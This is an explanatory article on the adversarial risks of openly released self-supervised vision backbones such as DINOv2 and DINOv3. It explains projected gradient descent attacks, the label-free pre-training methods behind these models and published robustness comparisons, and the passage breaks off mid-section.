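# Security and adversarial risks of openly released self-supervised vision models

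## Public vision backbones and adversarial examples

A vision backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other software can use. One program can use these features to name the object in a photograph, another can use the same features to outline it, and a third can use them to search an archive for similar pictures. Training a good backbone takes millions of images and a great deal of computing, so few organisations do it. Developers more often download a trained backbone and add a small component, called a head, that does a single task. Several widely used public backbones are self-supervised, which means their makers trained them on a task made from the images themselves, without human labels.

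Sharing backbones saves work, but it also lets anyone study a large part of many finished systems on a private computer. This matters because of adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong.

### A classifier in two parts

The running example is a small system whose backbone is ViT-S, the smallest model in Meta's DINOv2 family, and whose head is a linear classifier. To build the family, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a network of about a billion parameters on 142 million unlabelled images, then trained smaller networks to reproduce its outputs. ViT-S has 21 million parameters.

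A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. In DINOv2 these are 14 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all. Each patch enters the network as a vector called a patch token. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which isn't tied to any place in the image. Every layer then updates each token with information from all the others, and ViT-S finally outputs 257 vectors of 384 numbers each. A classifier can work from the class token alone, because it describes the whole image, but a program that outlines objects needs the patch tokens, which describe what appears at each location.

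For each class, the linear head multiplies the 384 features by that class's own 384 weights, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. The class with the highest score becomes the label. For the 20 object classes of PascalVOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, the head has 384 × 20 weights and 20 constants, or 7,700 numbers in total.

In the running example, the developer freezes the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains only the head. This works well enough to be common practice. With a frozen ViT-S and a linear classifier, Oquab and colleagues reached 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Their largest model reached 86.5% frozen and 88.5% after fine-tuning, or further training of all its weights, which they describe as optional. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on the successor family, also reports its main results without fine-tuning the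 backbone. A developer who keeps the backbone frozen ships a system in which more than 99.9% of the weights are an exact copy of a public file.

### How an attack finds its image

Tests of adversarial examples limit how much an attacker can change an image, since an attacker with no limit could simply replace it. This limit, called the budget and written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most eight levels. Much smaller changes can be enough to cause a misclassification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by altering pixel values by about one level.

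The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. It runs ordinary training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attack holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

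1. Begin with the original image, or with a random image inside the budget around it.
2. Run the image through the backbone and the head, and compute the loss against the correct label.
3. Work backwards through the network to obtain the gradient, which gives, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
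5. Pull any value that has gone further than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the range of a valid image. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2 with the new image, for a fixed number of rounds or until the label changes.

In symbols, with x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection, each round computes

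x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ].

With a perturbation limit ε of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a colour value whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit after four steps. Other values reverse direction because the gradient changes with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of size ε, which is faster but usually produces a weaker attack.

The case for treating the many-step version as a standard is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their images were small (handwritten digits and the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10), and there may be isolated worse cases that no restart finds. The attack can therefore prove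 that a system has a weakness by finding one image that fools it, but it cannot prove that the system has none.

Adversarial changes are computed as fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers, so changes much smaller than one level can be lost when the image is saved. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, rounded their attacked images, saved them as PNG files and reloaded them before measuring anything, which is sensible practice for anyone testing a real system.

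### Why noise is harmless and an attack is not

A network can handle a blurred or badly compressed photograph and still fail on a change nobody can see. Even a model far simpler than a transformer behaves this way.

Suppose a classifier with no backbone multiplies each of an image's 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values by a weight, adds the products, and labels the image "cat" if the total passes a threshold. Suppose also that every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative, and that every colour value changes by ε, up or down. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the change in the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of εm × √150,528, or about 388 εm. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the effects all add up and the total rises by 150,528 εm. This is 388 times the standard deviation for random signs,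 although each colour value changes by the same amount in both cases. Random signs would have to produce a change about 39 standard deviations from the mean to move the total even a tenth as far.

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. For normally distributed weights it is closer to 310, which barely affects the conclusion. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more generally that larger images give an attacker more small contributions to add together, even though the budget per pixel stays the same.

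Near a given image, many real networks are close enough to linear for the square-root relationship to hold. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between two classes curves only gently, random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of about √d to alter the classification, where d is the number of inputs. They also proved a version for attacks confined to a random subspace. With a hundredth of the dimensions available, the theory predicts a change ten times the worst case, and measurements on two ImageNet classifiers were within about 4% of that. For fully random noise on ImageNet images, they put the factor at roughly 400. In their illustration, noise strong enough to change a cauliflower's label to "artichoke" is plainly visible.

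The linear explanation of adversarial examples is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption by counting how often a network's behaviour switches from one linear piece to another along a path. Paths towards adversarial examples crossed more pieces than random paths did, which contradicts the idea that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives theoretical support for the role of image size. It proves that for many standard designs, before any training, vulnerability to small changes grows with the square root of the number of input values.

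Newer experiments suggest the same for trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, prepared the same photographs at four resolutions and attacked separate models for each. One design, like the running example, put a small trained head on a frozen public backbone (OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images). On pictures of vegetable seeds, the average squared change needed to fool it in 90% of cases fell about tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. A larger network input cannot explain this drop, because the researchers resized every picture to 224 × 224 before it reached CLIP. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks.

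Using DINOv2, Pulfer and colleagues built almost exactly the running example, a frozen ViT-S with a head trained on PascalVOC, and a second system with a head for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. They then compared ordinary damage from common image edits with deliberate damage from a task-specific attack, which uses the gradient through both the backbone and the head.

| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
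|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Blur | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Rotation by 90° | 88.5 | 65.7 |
| Shrinking to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |
| Vertical flip | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Task-specific attack | 0.0 | 11.8 |

The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines. Pulfer and colleagues kept the attack weak, fixing its average strength at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This is a root-mean-square change of 1% of the pixel range, or about two and a half levels out of 255. (Moving every value by the full 8/255 would give about 30 decibels, a much stronger disturbance.) A vertical flip changes nearly every pixel but lowers the classifier's accuracy by only eight points, whereas the attack reduced it to zero. The comparison doesn't include random noise of the same strength, which would have been the closest match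 to the linear example, but the Fawzi result suggests that such noise would do little damage.

The two halves of that table match a distinction Pulfer and colleagues make between robust systems, which cope with ordinary degradation, and secure systems, which cope with someone trying to break them. The full title of the DINOv2 paper includes the phrase "robust visual features", and its robustness tests use unusual, corrupted or hand-drawn images. A good score on those tests is little evidence of how a model would do on the last row of the table.

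### What the attacker knows

Step 3 of the attack requires the weights, and an attacker may not have them all, so researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything, which in the running example means the ViT-S, the 7,700 parameters in the head and any preprocessing. The 0.0% in the table assumes this level of knowledge. A grey-box attacker knows part of the target, including at least the backbone if it is public. A black-box attacker sees at most the system's outputs.

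Papers use "grey-box" and "white-box" differently, so it helps to check what a given paper means. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use "grey-box" only for an attacker who does not know the target's architecture and trains a substitute model on the available data. Pulfer and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the backbone but has never seen the head.

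An attacker without the target model's weights can compute an adversarial example on a different model, called the source model, and try it on the target. If the target also misclassifies the example, the attack has transferred. Transfer can be more successful in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two classifiers of handwritten digits, one of them trained to resist attacks. Examples computed on the resistant classifier caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, compared with 19.6% in the other direction.

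### What "openly released" can mean

Backbones described as "open" differ in what their makers release. In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) compared nine models item by item. For CLIP, only the final weights are public. DINOv2's weights and training code are public, but its training images are not. For Franca, their own model, the weights, training code, training data and intermediate checkpoints are all public.

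Terms of use also differ. Meta offers DINOv2 under Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence, and the ViT-S weights are a single 88.2-megabyte file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Meta's *dinov2-small*). Users of the successor family must accept Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), which prohibits military uses and reverse engineering, among other things. Some publishers also restrict downloads. Anyone can view the page for PathDINOv3, a model for analysing tissue samples, but visitors must share contact details and accept conditions before downloading the files (*Model Card for PathDINOv3*).

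Projected gradient descent requires only a model's weights and the code to run them. Training images and intermediate checkpoints may help in other ways, but they aren't needed to compute the gradient. A licence or an access gate can deter people and leave a record of who downloaded the weights, which is relevant to the decision to publish, but neither limits what someone can compute with the weights after downloading them.

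In the running example, an attacker who downloads the public weights gets all but 7,700 of the model's roughly 21 million parameters. This count may overstate the attacker's advantage, because the missing parameters, which form the head, determine which features affect the answer, and because the developer may have retrained the backbone or never disclosed which one the model uses. It may also understate the advantage, because some attacks disturb the features themselves and don't need the head.

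## Choosing a backbone: how label-free pre-training works

A head on a frozen backbone can use only the information in the backbone's features, and the pre-training task largely determines what that information is. In every self-supervised task, the training software generates each question along with its correct answer, so people don't have to label the images. Most of these tasks also need a safeguard against collapse, a failure in which the network gives the same output for every image. Collapse can occur because many tasks lower the loss when two versions of an image get similar outputs, and a constant output makes them identical even though it carries no information about the image.

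The first pre-training tasks were puzzles. *DINOv3* traces them to 2015 to 2018, when vision researchers were imitating language models, which learn by predicting one part of a text from another. In the rotation task, software turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. In the jigsaw task, the network works out the order of shuffled tiles, and in colourisation it predicts the colours of a greyscale picture. Collapse is not a threat, because a network that always gives the same answer gets only a quarter of the rotations right. However, a network can sometimes solve a puzzle using a narrow clue. For example, it can predict the angle of most landscapes by finding the sky, without learning much about what is in them. Such networks would be a poor choice for a new system today, but some security studies still test them.

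### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning replaced the puzzle with a matching task. The software makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by randomly cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. The network turns each view into a vector. Training pulls together the two vectors from the same image and pushes them away from the vectors of other images, called negatives.

SimCLR (2020) takes its negatives from the same training batch, so it works best with batches of thousands of images. MoCo (2019) avoids such large batches by keeping a queue of vectors from earlier batches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, describes this queue as a dynamic dictionary. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the queued vectors, so old and new ones stay comparable.

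Both methods use a loss known as InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two views of one image, each s⁻ is the similarity to one negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability the network would assign to the true partner if it had to choose between that partner and the negatives.

If an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its true partner and similarities of 0.2 and 0 to two negatives, the three exponentials at a temperature of 0.1 are 2,981, 7.4 and 1. The true partner accounts for 99.7% of the total and the loss is about 0.003, so training on this image barely changes the network further. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1, the true partner accounts for only 67%, and the loss is 0.41. The closer negative accounts for 88% of the push away from negatives at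 0.1, compared with 60% at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images that the network still confuses.

The same formula shows why contrastive networks don't collapse. If every image had the same vector, all three similarities would be 1 and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10, at any temperature. A drawback is that some negatives are poor. For example, two photographs of different cats count as a mismatch, so the loss pushes them apart even though most users would want them close together.

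Contrastive features retain the information that altered versions of the same image share. If a crop of a dog's head has to match a crop of its back, the vector must record something about the whole dog, and the dog's exact position and colour have little effect on it.

### Learning without negatives

BYOL (2020) also uses two views of each image, but no negatives. One network processes the first view, and a small module called the predictor uses the output to predict the vector that a second network produces for the other view. The loss is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target. Gradients update only the first network, and the second network's weights are a moving average of the first's.

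The network could bring this loss to zero by collapsing to a constant output, but in practice BYOL doesn't collapse. The asymmetry between its two sides seems to be the reason. In later experiments with SimSiam, a simpler method, training worked without the moving average but collapsed if gradients flowed through both sides.

Barlow Twins and VICReg, both from 2021, put the safeguard into the loss instead. Barlow Twins computes a table C of correlations over a batch. The entry Cᵢⱼ compares the i-th number in the output for the first view with the j-th number in the output for the second:

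L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is small when each number agrees across the two views. The second is small when different numbers carry different information, so minimizing it stops the network from repeating one useful measurement hundreds of times. A constant output has no variation to correlate, so it cannot bring the diagonal entries to 1. VICReg pursues the same aims with three separate terms. The first is the squared distance between the two vectors, and the second penalizes covariance between different output numbers. The third penalizes any output number whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, so it is largest for a collapsed network.

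SwAV (2020) uses clustering. It learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and assigns one view of an image to them. The network then predicts that assignment from another view of the same image. A balancing step called Sinkhorn–Knopp spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes so that the images don't all end up at the same one. SwAV also introduced multi-crop, which takes two large crops and several small ones from each image. Small crops need less computation, so the network can train on more views with the same computing budget.

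### Self-distillation

DINO (2021) joins the moving average of BYOL to the prototypes of SwAV. Its two networks have the same design. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher sees only large crops while the student sees large and small ones, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's answer for a different crop. In the notation of Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, simplified slightly, with h for the scores that each network gives to the prototypes,

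p(teacher) = softmax( (h(teacher) − c) / τ(teacher) )

p(student) = softmax( h(student) / τ(student) )

L = − Σ p(teacher) · log p(student)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The vector c, called the centre, is a running average of the teacher's scores over many images, and subtracting it is called centring. The teacher has a lower temperature than the student, which concentrates its probabilities on the highest scores, an effect called sharpening.

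A small example shows why DINO needs both centring and a low teacher temperature. Suppose there are three prototypes and the teacher gives the first one a high score for every image. For one photograph the scores are 5.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and the centre is 5.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Without centring, the first prototype would take nearly all the probability for every image, which is collapse. Subtracting the centre leaves 0, 0.2 and −0.1. Applying softmax directly to these would give 32%, 39% and 29%, and a teacher that drifts towards equal probabilities for every image has also collapsed. Dividing by 0.04 first, the teacher temperature at which Fu and colleagues begin training, puts 99% on the second prototype, which gives the student a definite target specific to this photograph.

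### Masked prediction and prediction in feature space

A masked autoencoder, or MAE (2021), learns from a single view of each image. If a 224 × 224 pixel image is cut into 16 × 16 patches, MAE hides 147 of the 196 patches (75%) and runs the backbone on the other 49. A small decoder then rebuilds the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. Collapse isn't an issue because the pixels are a fixed target that differs from image to image. After training, the developer discards the decoder. The features have to hold enough about colour, texture and position to continue a pattern across a gap, but the loss doesn't push two photographs of the same kind of object towards similar features.

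iBOT (2021) also hides patches but asks for something more abstract than pixels. The teacher sees the complete image and gives each patch a probability distribution over prototypes. The student, which sees a masked version, has to predict the teacher's distribution at each hidden position. With M for the set of hidden patches and q for the distributions, the loss is

L = −(1/|M|) Σ(i in M) q(teacher, i) · log q(student, i)

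iBOT applies DINO's loss patch by patch, with the same centring and sharpening, alongside DINO's own loss on the class token.

I-JEPA (2023) also drops the prototypes. It uses one visible part of an image to predict the feature vectors that a moving-average copy of the network produces for several hidden blocks. These vectors can omit unpredictable detail, such as the exact arrangement of leaves on a tree, which a pixel loss would make the network predict. As with BYOL, only the asymmetry between the two branches prevents collapse.

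One successor, V-JEPA 2 (2025), applies the idea to video. V-JEPA 2.1 trains on images and videos together and, as *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) explains, includes visible patches in the loss as well as hidden ones. On ADE20K, a standard test of labelling every region of a scene, Fu and colleagues measured scores of 24.4 for V-JEPA 2 and 47.8 for V-JEPA 2.1, both with one billion parameters. Another successor, LeJEPA (2025), replaces the asymmetry with a loss term that penalizes collapse by pushing the features towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

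### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine the objectives

The most widely reused label-free backbones add several of these losses together. DINOv2 and the first phase of DINOv3 both minimise

L = L(DINO) + L(iBOT) + 0.1 · L(KoLeo)

The KoLeo term spreads the features of a batch apart. *DINOv3* also uses SwAV's balancing step in place of DINO's centring.

In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained a ViT-L on ImageNet more than 20 times, changing the recipe each time to find which parts of it matter. They measured classification by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. They also measured correspondence, which is how often the patch features match a point on one object to the same part of another, such as the wingtips of two birds.

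| Training recipe | Classification accuracy (%) | Correspondence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT losses, 2 large and 8 small crops | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| DINO loss alone, same crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| DINO loss alone, 2 large crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| iBOT loss alone | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Training with the masked loss alone collapsed, but adding it to the DINO loss improved correspondence by more than ten points. Small crops mainly helped classification. Taking the two crops from different images of the same class cut correspondence to 7.3%, and using one crop twice with different colours cut it to 20.1%. Seeing the same object in two displaced crops therefore appears to create most of the structure, which the masked loss then refines. These results are for ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and Sunagad and colleagues acknowledge that the masked loss may matter more with larger collections.

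DINOv3 started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, used DINOv2's features to group them by content, and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion images. It also added images similar to those in existing research datasets, along with some of the datasets themselves. This selection matters more for some uses than for others. In shorter trial runs, replacing unselected images with the final mixture raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a test of naming plant and animal species.

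The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters. Over its million training steps, classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. DINOv2 had a milder form of this problem. The patch features were growing more like the class token, so they described the whole image and lost information about each location.

Gram anchoring is the repair. For each image, the software lists the similarity between every pair of patches. A 256-pixel crop has 256 patches, so the list is a table of 256 × 256 numbers, called a Gram matrix. A copy of the teacher from early in training, when the patch features were still good, supplies a reference table, and a new loss penalises the difference:

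L(Gram) = ‖ X(student) X(student)ᵀ − X(early) X(early)ᵀ ‖²

Each row of X is the feature vector of one patch, scaled to length 1. The loss constrains only the similarities between patches. For example, it would not change if all the student's vectors rotated together. This lets the network keep improving its features while the similarities between patches stay the same.

DINOv3 added this loss only after the first million training steps, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. In the paper's comparison of variants, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early network processed the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. The benefit may vary between models. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant of the method anchored to a DINO network clearly improved correspondence in a ViT-B but not consistently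 in a ViT-L.

Few developers can run a model with 6.7 billion parameters, so the public family includes smaller ones, from a ViT-S with 21 million parameters to a ViT-H+ with 800 million. Each was trained with the large model as a fixed teacher, in place of the moving-average one. A fixed teacher doesn't drift, and these students needed no Gram anchoring. *DINOv3* reports that the ViT-L comes close to its teacher on many tasks.

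The patch features still have defects. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes a fixed pattern in six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models that a single image of pure noise can reveal. Removing the pattern improved label-free object discovery for every model on all nine datasets, and adding DINOv3's pattern to the original DINO's features made DINO worse at it. The DINOv3 paper reports that its largest model had the best object-discovery scores of any backbone it compared. These results don't directly conflict, because the DINOv3 paper used the final output features and tuned the method for each backbone, while the later study used keys, the intermediate vectors that a transformer uses to decide which patches exchange information.

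Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, found strong artefacts along the image borders in DINOv3's ViT-L. They suspect that these artefacts make it perform worse than the smaller ViT-B when patches are grouped only by similarity. A trained head seems to compensate for the artefacts. When Fu and colleagues added a linear layer to each model, the ViT-L scored 55.0 on ADE20K and the ViT-B scored 51.7.

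### Global shape and local texture

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence on how the families' features differ. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, they compared transformers trained by contrastive learning with others trained by masked prediction. In the contrastive networks, attention reached across the whole image and followed the shapes of objects, particularly in the later layers. Their features relied on low frequencies, the broad light and dark areas that outline a shape. The masked networks relied on high frequencies, the fine detail that makes up texture, and most of their distinctive processing happened in the early layers.

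Each tendency has a drawback. A linear classifier could separate images well using the contrastive features, but attention became nearly the same for every patch, which Park and colleagues link to weaker results on tasks such as segmentation.

Yu and colleagues add that masked networks also encode position. When they grouped MAE's keys by similarity, patches from the bottom-left corner of unrelated photographs ended up in the same group. DINO's keys grouped much more by content. Yu and colleagues class iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 as masked models because their training includes a masked loss, and their keys also showed strong effects of position. The 2023 contrast therefore describes pure methods better than the mixtures that people now download.

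What a network learns to predict may matter more than whether patches are hidden from it. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) tested thirteen frozen backbones on 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly alike. Each backbone had to find another photograph of the same statue by comparing features, without further training. DINO found the right statue for 92.0% of the photographs and DINOv3 for 94.4%, while MAE scored 46.8% and I-JEPA 55.6%. EVA-02, which also hides patches but predicts CLIP's features for them, reached 84.5%.

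Fu and colleagues saw something similar when they always hid the patches on object outlines. This alone made almost no difference, but depth estimation improved by about three points when the network also had to predict the geometry of the outlines.

Kargın's low scores for masked models depend partly on the method, which averaged their patch features into one vector. The models also differ in training data as well as task. Still, the scores show what happens when a developer uses a masked model in the simplest way.

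### Why CLIP and SigLIP are a different case

CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It uses the InfoNCE loss, except that the correct match for an image is its own caption and the negatives are the captions of other images. SigLIP (2023) replaces the choice among many captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair.

*DINOv3* calls models trained on image captions weakly supervised, because people wrote the captions, which name what is in the picture. The term means learning from human information that nobody produced as training labels. Developers reuse these models in the same way as self-supervised ones, and an attacker can obtain gradients from them just as easily.

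The boundary between label-free and caption-trained backbones is not sharp. SigLIP 2 (2025) adds self-supervised losses to the caption loss. NVIDIA's C-RADIOv3 learned to reproduce the features of several other backbones, including DINOv2. DINOv3 adds a text encoder after pre-training but keeps the backbone frozen, so captions don't affect the backbone's weights. Even DINOv2 and DINOv3 depend partly on human choices, because research datasets compiled by people guided the selection of their training images. "Label-free" here means only that their losses use no labels.

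Training on captions affects which details a network's features capture. Kargın repeated the statue search after removing every photograph taken by the person who took the query. DINOv3 still found the right statue for 85.2% of the photographs and DINOv2 for 81.8%, but the caption-trained models, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, fell to 75.0% and 54.1%. Captions seldom include the details that distinguish one bronze dwarf from another, so training on them does less to make a network encode those details.

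### What speaks for each family

No single public model leads on everything at the end of 2026. Two recent arrivals stand beside DINOv3: V-JEPA 2.1, and LingBot-Vision, which Fu and colleagues at the company Robbyant released in July. LingBot-Vision combines the DINO and iBOT losses with their outline task and needed only 161 million images. They compared models of about 300 million parameters, all frozen and with a single linear layer on top:

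| Backbone (ViT-L) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation score | Indoor depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.4 | 48.6 | 0.411 |
| DINOv3 | 87.3 | 55.0 | 0.351 |
| LingBot-Vision | 86.4 | 52.8 | 0.310 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | not given | 46.3 | 0.346 |
| Franca | 82.5 | 45.9 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.7 | 43.0 | 0.516 |

These figures come from a team comparing its own model with others, but they closely match those in the DINOv3 paper where the two overlap. None of the scores measures resistance to attack.

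Backbones differ only slightly in ordinary classification with a small head. Replacing the running example's DINOv2 ViT-S with DINOv3's ViT-S would not improve ImageNet accuracy, which Fu and colleagues measured at 80.8% for DINOv2 and 80.4% for DINOv3. The reason to switch would be segmentation or depth, where DINOv3 is better at every size they tested. LingBot-Vision's ViT-S has the best ImageNet accuracy of the three, at 82.2%, but it scored 64.3 for segmentation on street scenes, far below DINOv3's 73.4. Among the largest models, those trained on captions keep a small lead in classification. The DINOv3 paper reports 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 88.4% for DINOv3, though DINOv3 made far fewer errors on images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions.

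Self-distillation has an advantage in finding the same object again in a large archive. DINOv3 and C-RADIOv3 scored highest in Kargın's comparison, at 94.4% and 94.7%, with overlapping margins of error. Kargın didn't test C-RADIOv4, which NVIDIA had released in January 2026.

The order reverses when the backbone feeds a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connected 70 frozen backbones to each of three small language models and averaged the results of eleven tests. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, another caption-trained family, took the top places. The best combination averaged 55.0, while DINOv2's largest model reached 44.4 with the same language model. Much of that gap comes from tests that require reading. On questions about text in photographs, the best SigLIP 2 model scored 47.8 and DINOv2 scored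 10.7. Higher resolution explains only part of this difference, because a SigLIP 2 model with 224-pixel images still scored 37.6. On a test of whether the system invents objects that aren't in the picture, DINOv2 did slightly better than the overall winner.

A system that searches images by typed description also needs features aligned with text. The text-aligned versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 are strong at outlining objects named in words, but according to *Clipstral* (2026) they trail the SigLIP models at matching whole images to captions. The Clipstral model, which is caption-trained, beats SigLIP 2 at that task.

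For video, the better backbone depends on whether motion matters. In the DINOv3 paper's tests, V-JEPA 2 led by almost four points on a dataset of hand movements that can't be told apart using a single frame, while DINOv3 led by more than four on one where the objects and setting are enough to identify the action.

Masked autoencoders work best when the developer intends to train the whole network further, because training can reorganise features that a simple head can't use. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compared backbones on outdoor scenes. With the same model size and training settings, self-supervised and masked pre-training outperformed caption training. When the network design was also the same, a backbone with DINOv3-style pre-training scored 70.4% and one with masked pre-training scored 68.6%, a much smaller gap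 than in Kargın's search with frozen features.

The older contrastive and decorrelation methods no longer lead any of these comparisons, but they are still attractive to a team that wants to pre-train a modest backbone on its own unusual images, such as microscope slides. Barlow Twins and VICReg in particular need neither negatives nor a teacher, and their losses contain explicit terms that prevent collapse.

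## Comparing how easily the families are fooled

The most detailed evidence on whether the choice of pre-training method can make a system harder to attack comes from Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They found that self-supervised backbones generally withstood attacks better than a supervised one in classification, but that this advantage largely disappeared in segmentation and detection. Even the classification advantage looks modest in their detailed results, because most of it appears under weak attacks.

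### Eight backbones under attack

Seven of the eight backbones are self-supervised: Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, MoCo v3, SimCLR, SwAV and VICReg. The eighth was trained with ImageNet's labels. All are ResNet-50s, an older convolutional design with 23.5 million parameters, trained on the same 1.28 million images, but their training differs in length and in how the images are altered. In the main tests, the backbone stays frozen.

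For classification, Çağatan and colleagues ran 34 attack configurations. Eighteen compute a separate change for each image. These include Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 or 40 steps. A few of the eighteen use only the model's outputs. The other sixteen produce universal perturbations, each a single change meant to fool the model on many images.

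The FGSM and PGD budgets are 0.25 and 1, with no unit given. The unit is almost certainly 1/255, because the FGSM accuracies for two of the transformers they also tested are identical to those that *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports at 0.25/255 and 1/255. Both budgets are small, at most an eighth of the common 8/255.

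The table gives each score before and after attack, averaged over all the attacks for that task.

| Frozen ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine other datasets (%) | Segmentation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
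| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

### How large the advantage is in classification

On ImageNet, four self-supervised backbones are clearly more accurate than the supervised one under attack, DINO is about equal to it, and SwAV and SimCLR are less accurate. The paper's summary is more favourable to the self-supervised models, partly because it ranks models by relative drop, the share of the original accuracy that the attacks remove. SimCLR ranks above the supervised model on this measure because it loses 53% of its accuracy rather than 55%, but it labels fewer images correctly under attack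 because it started with lower accuracy. Someone running a system will usually care more about the remaining accuracy than the relative drop.

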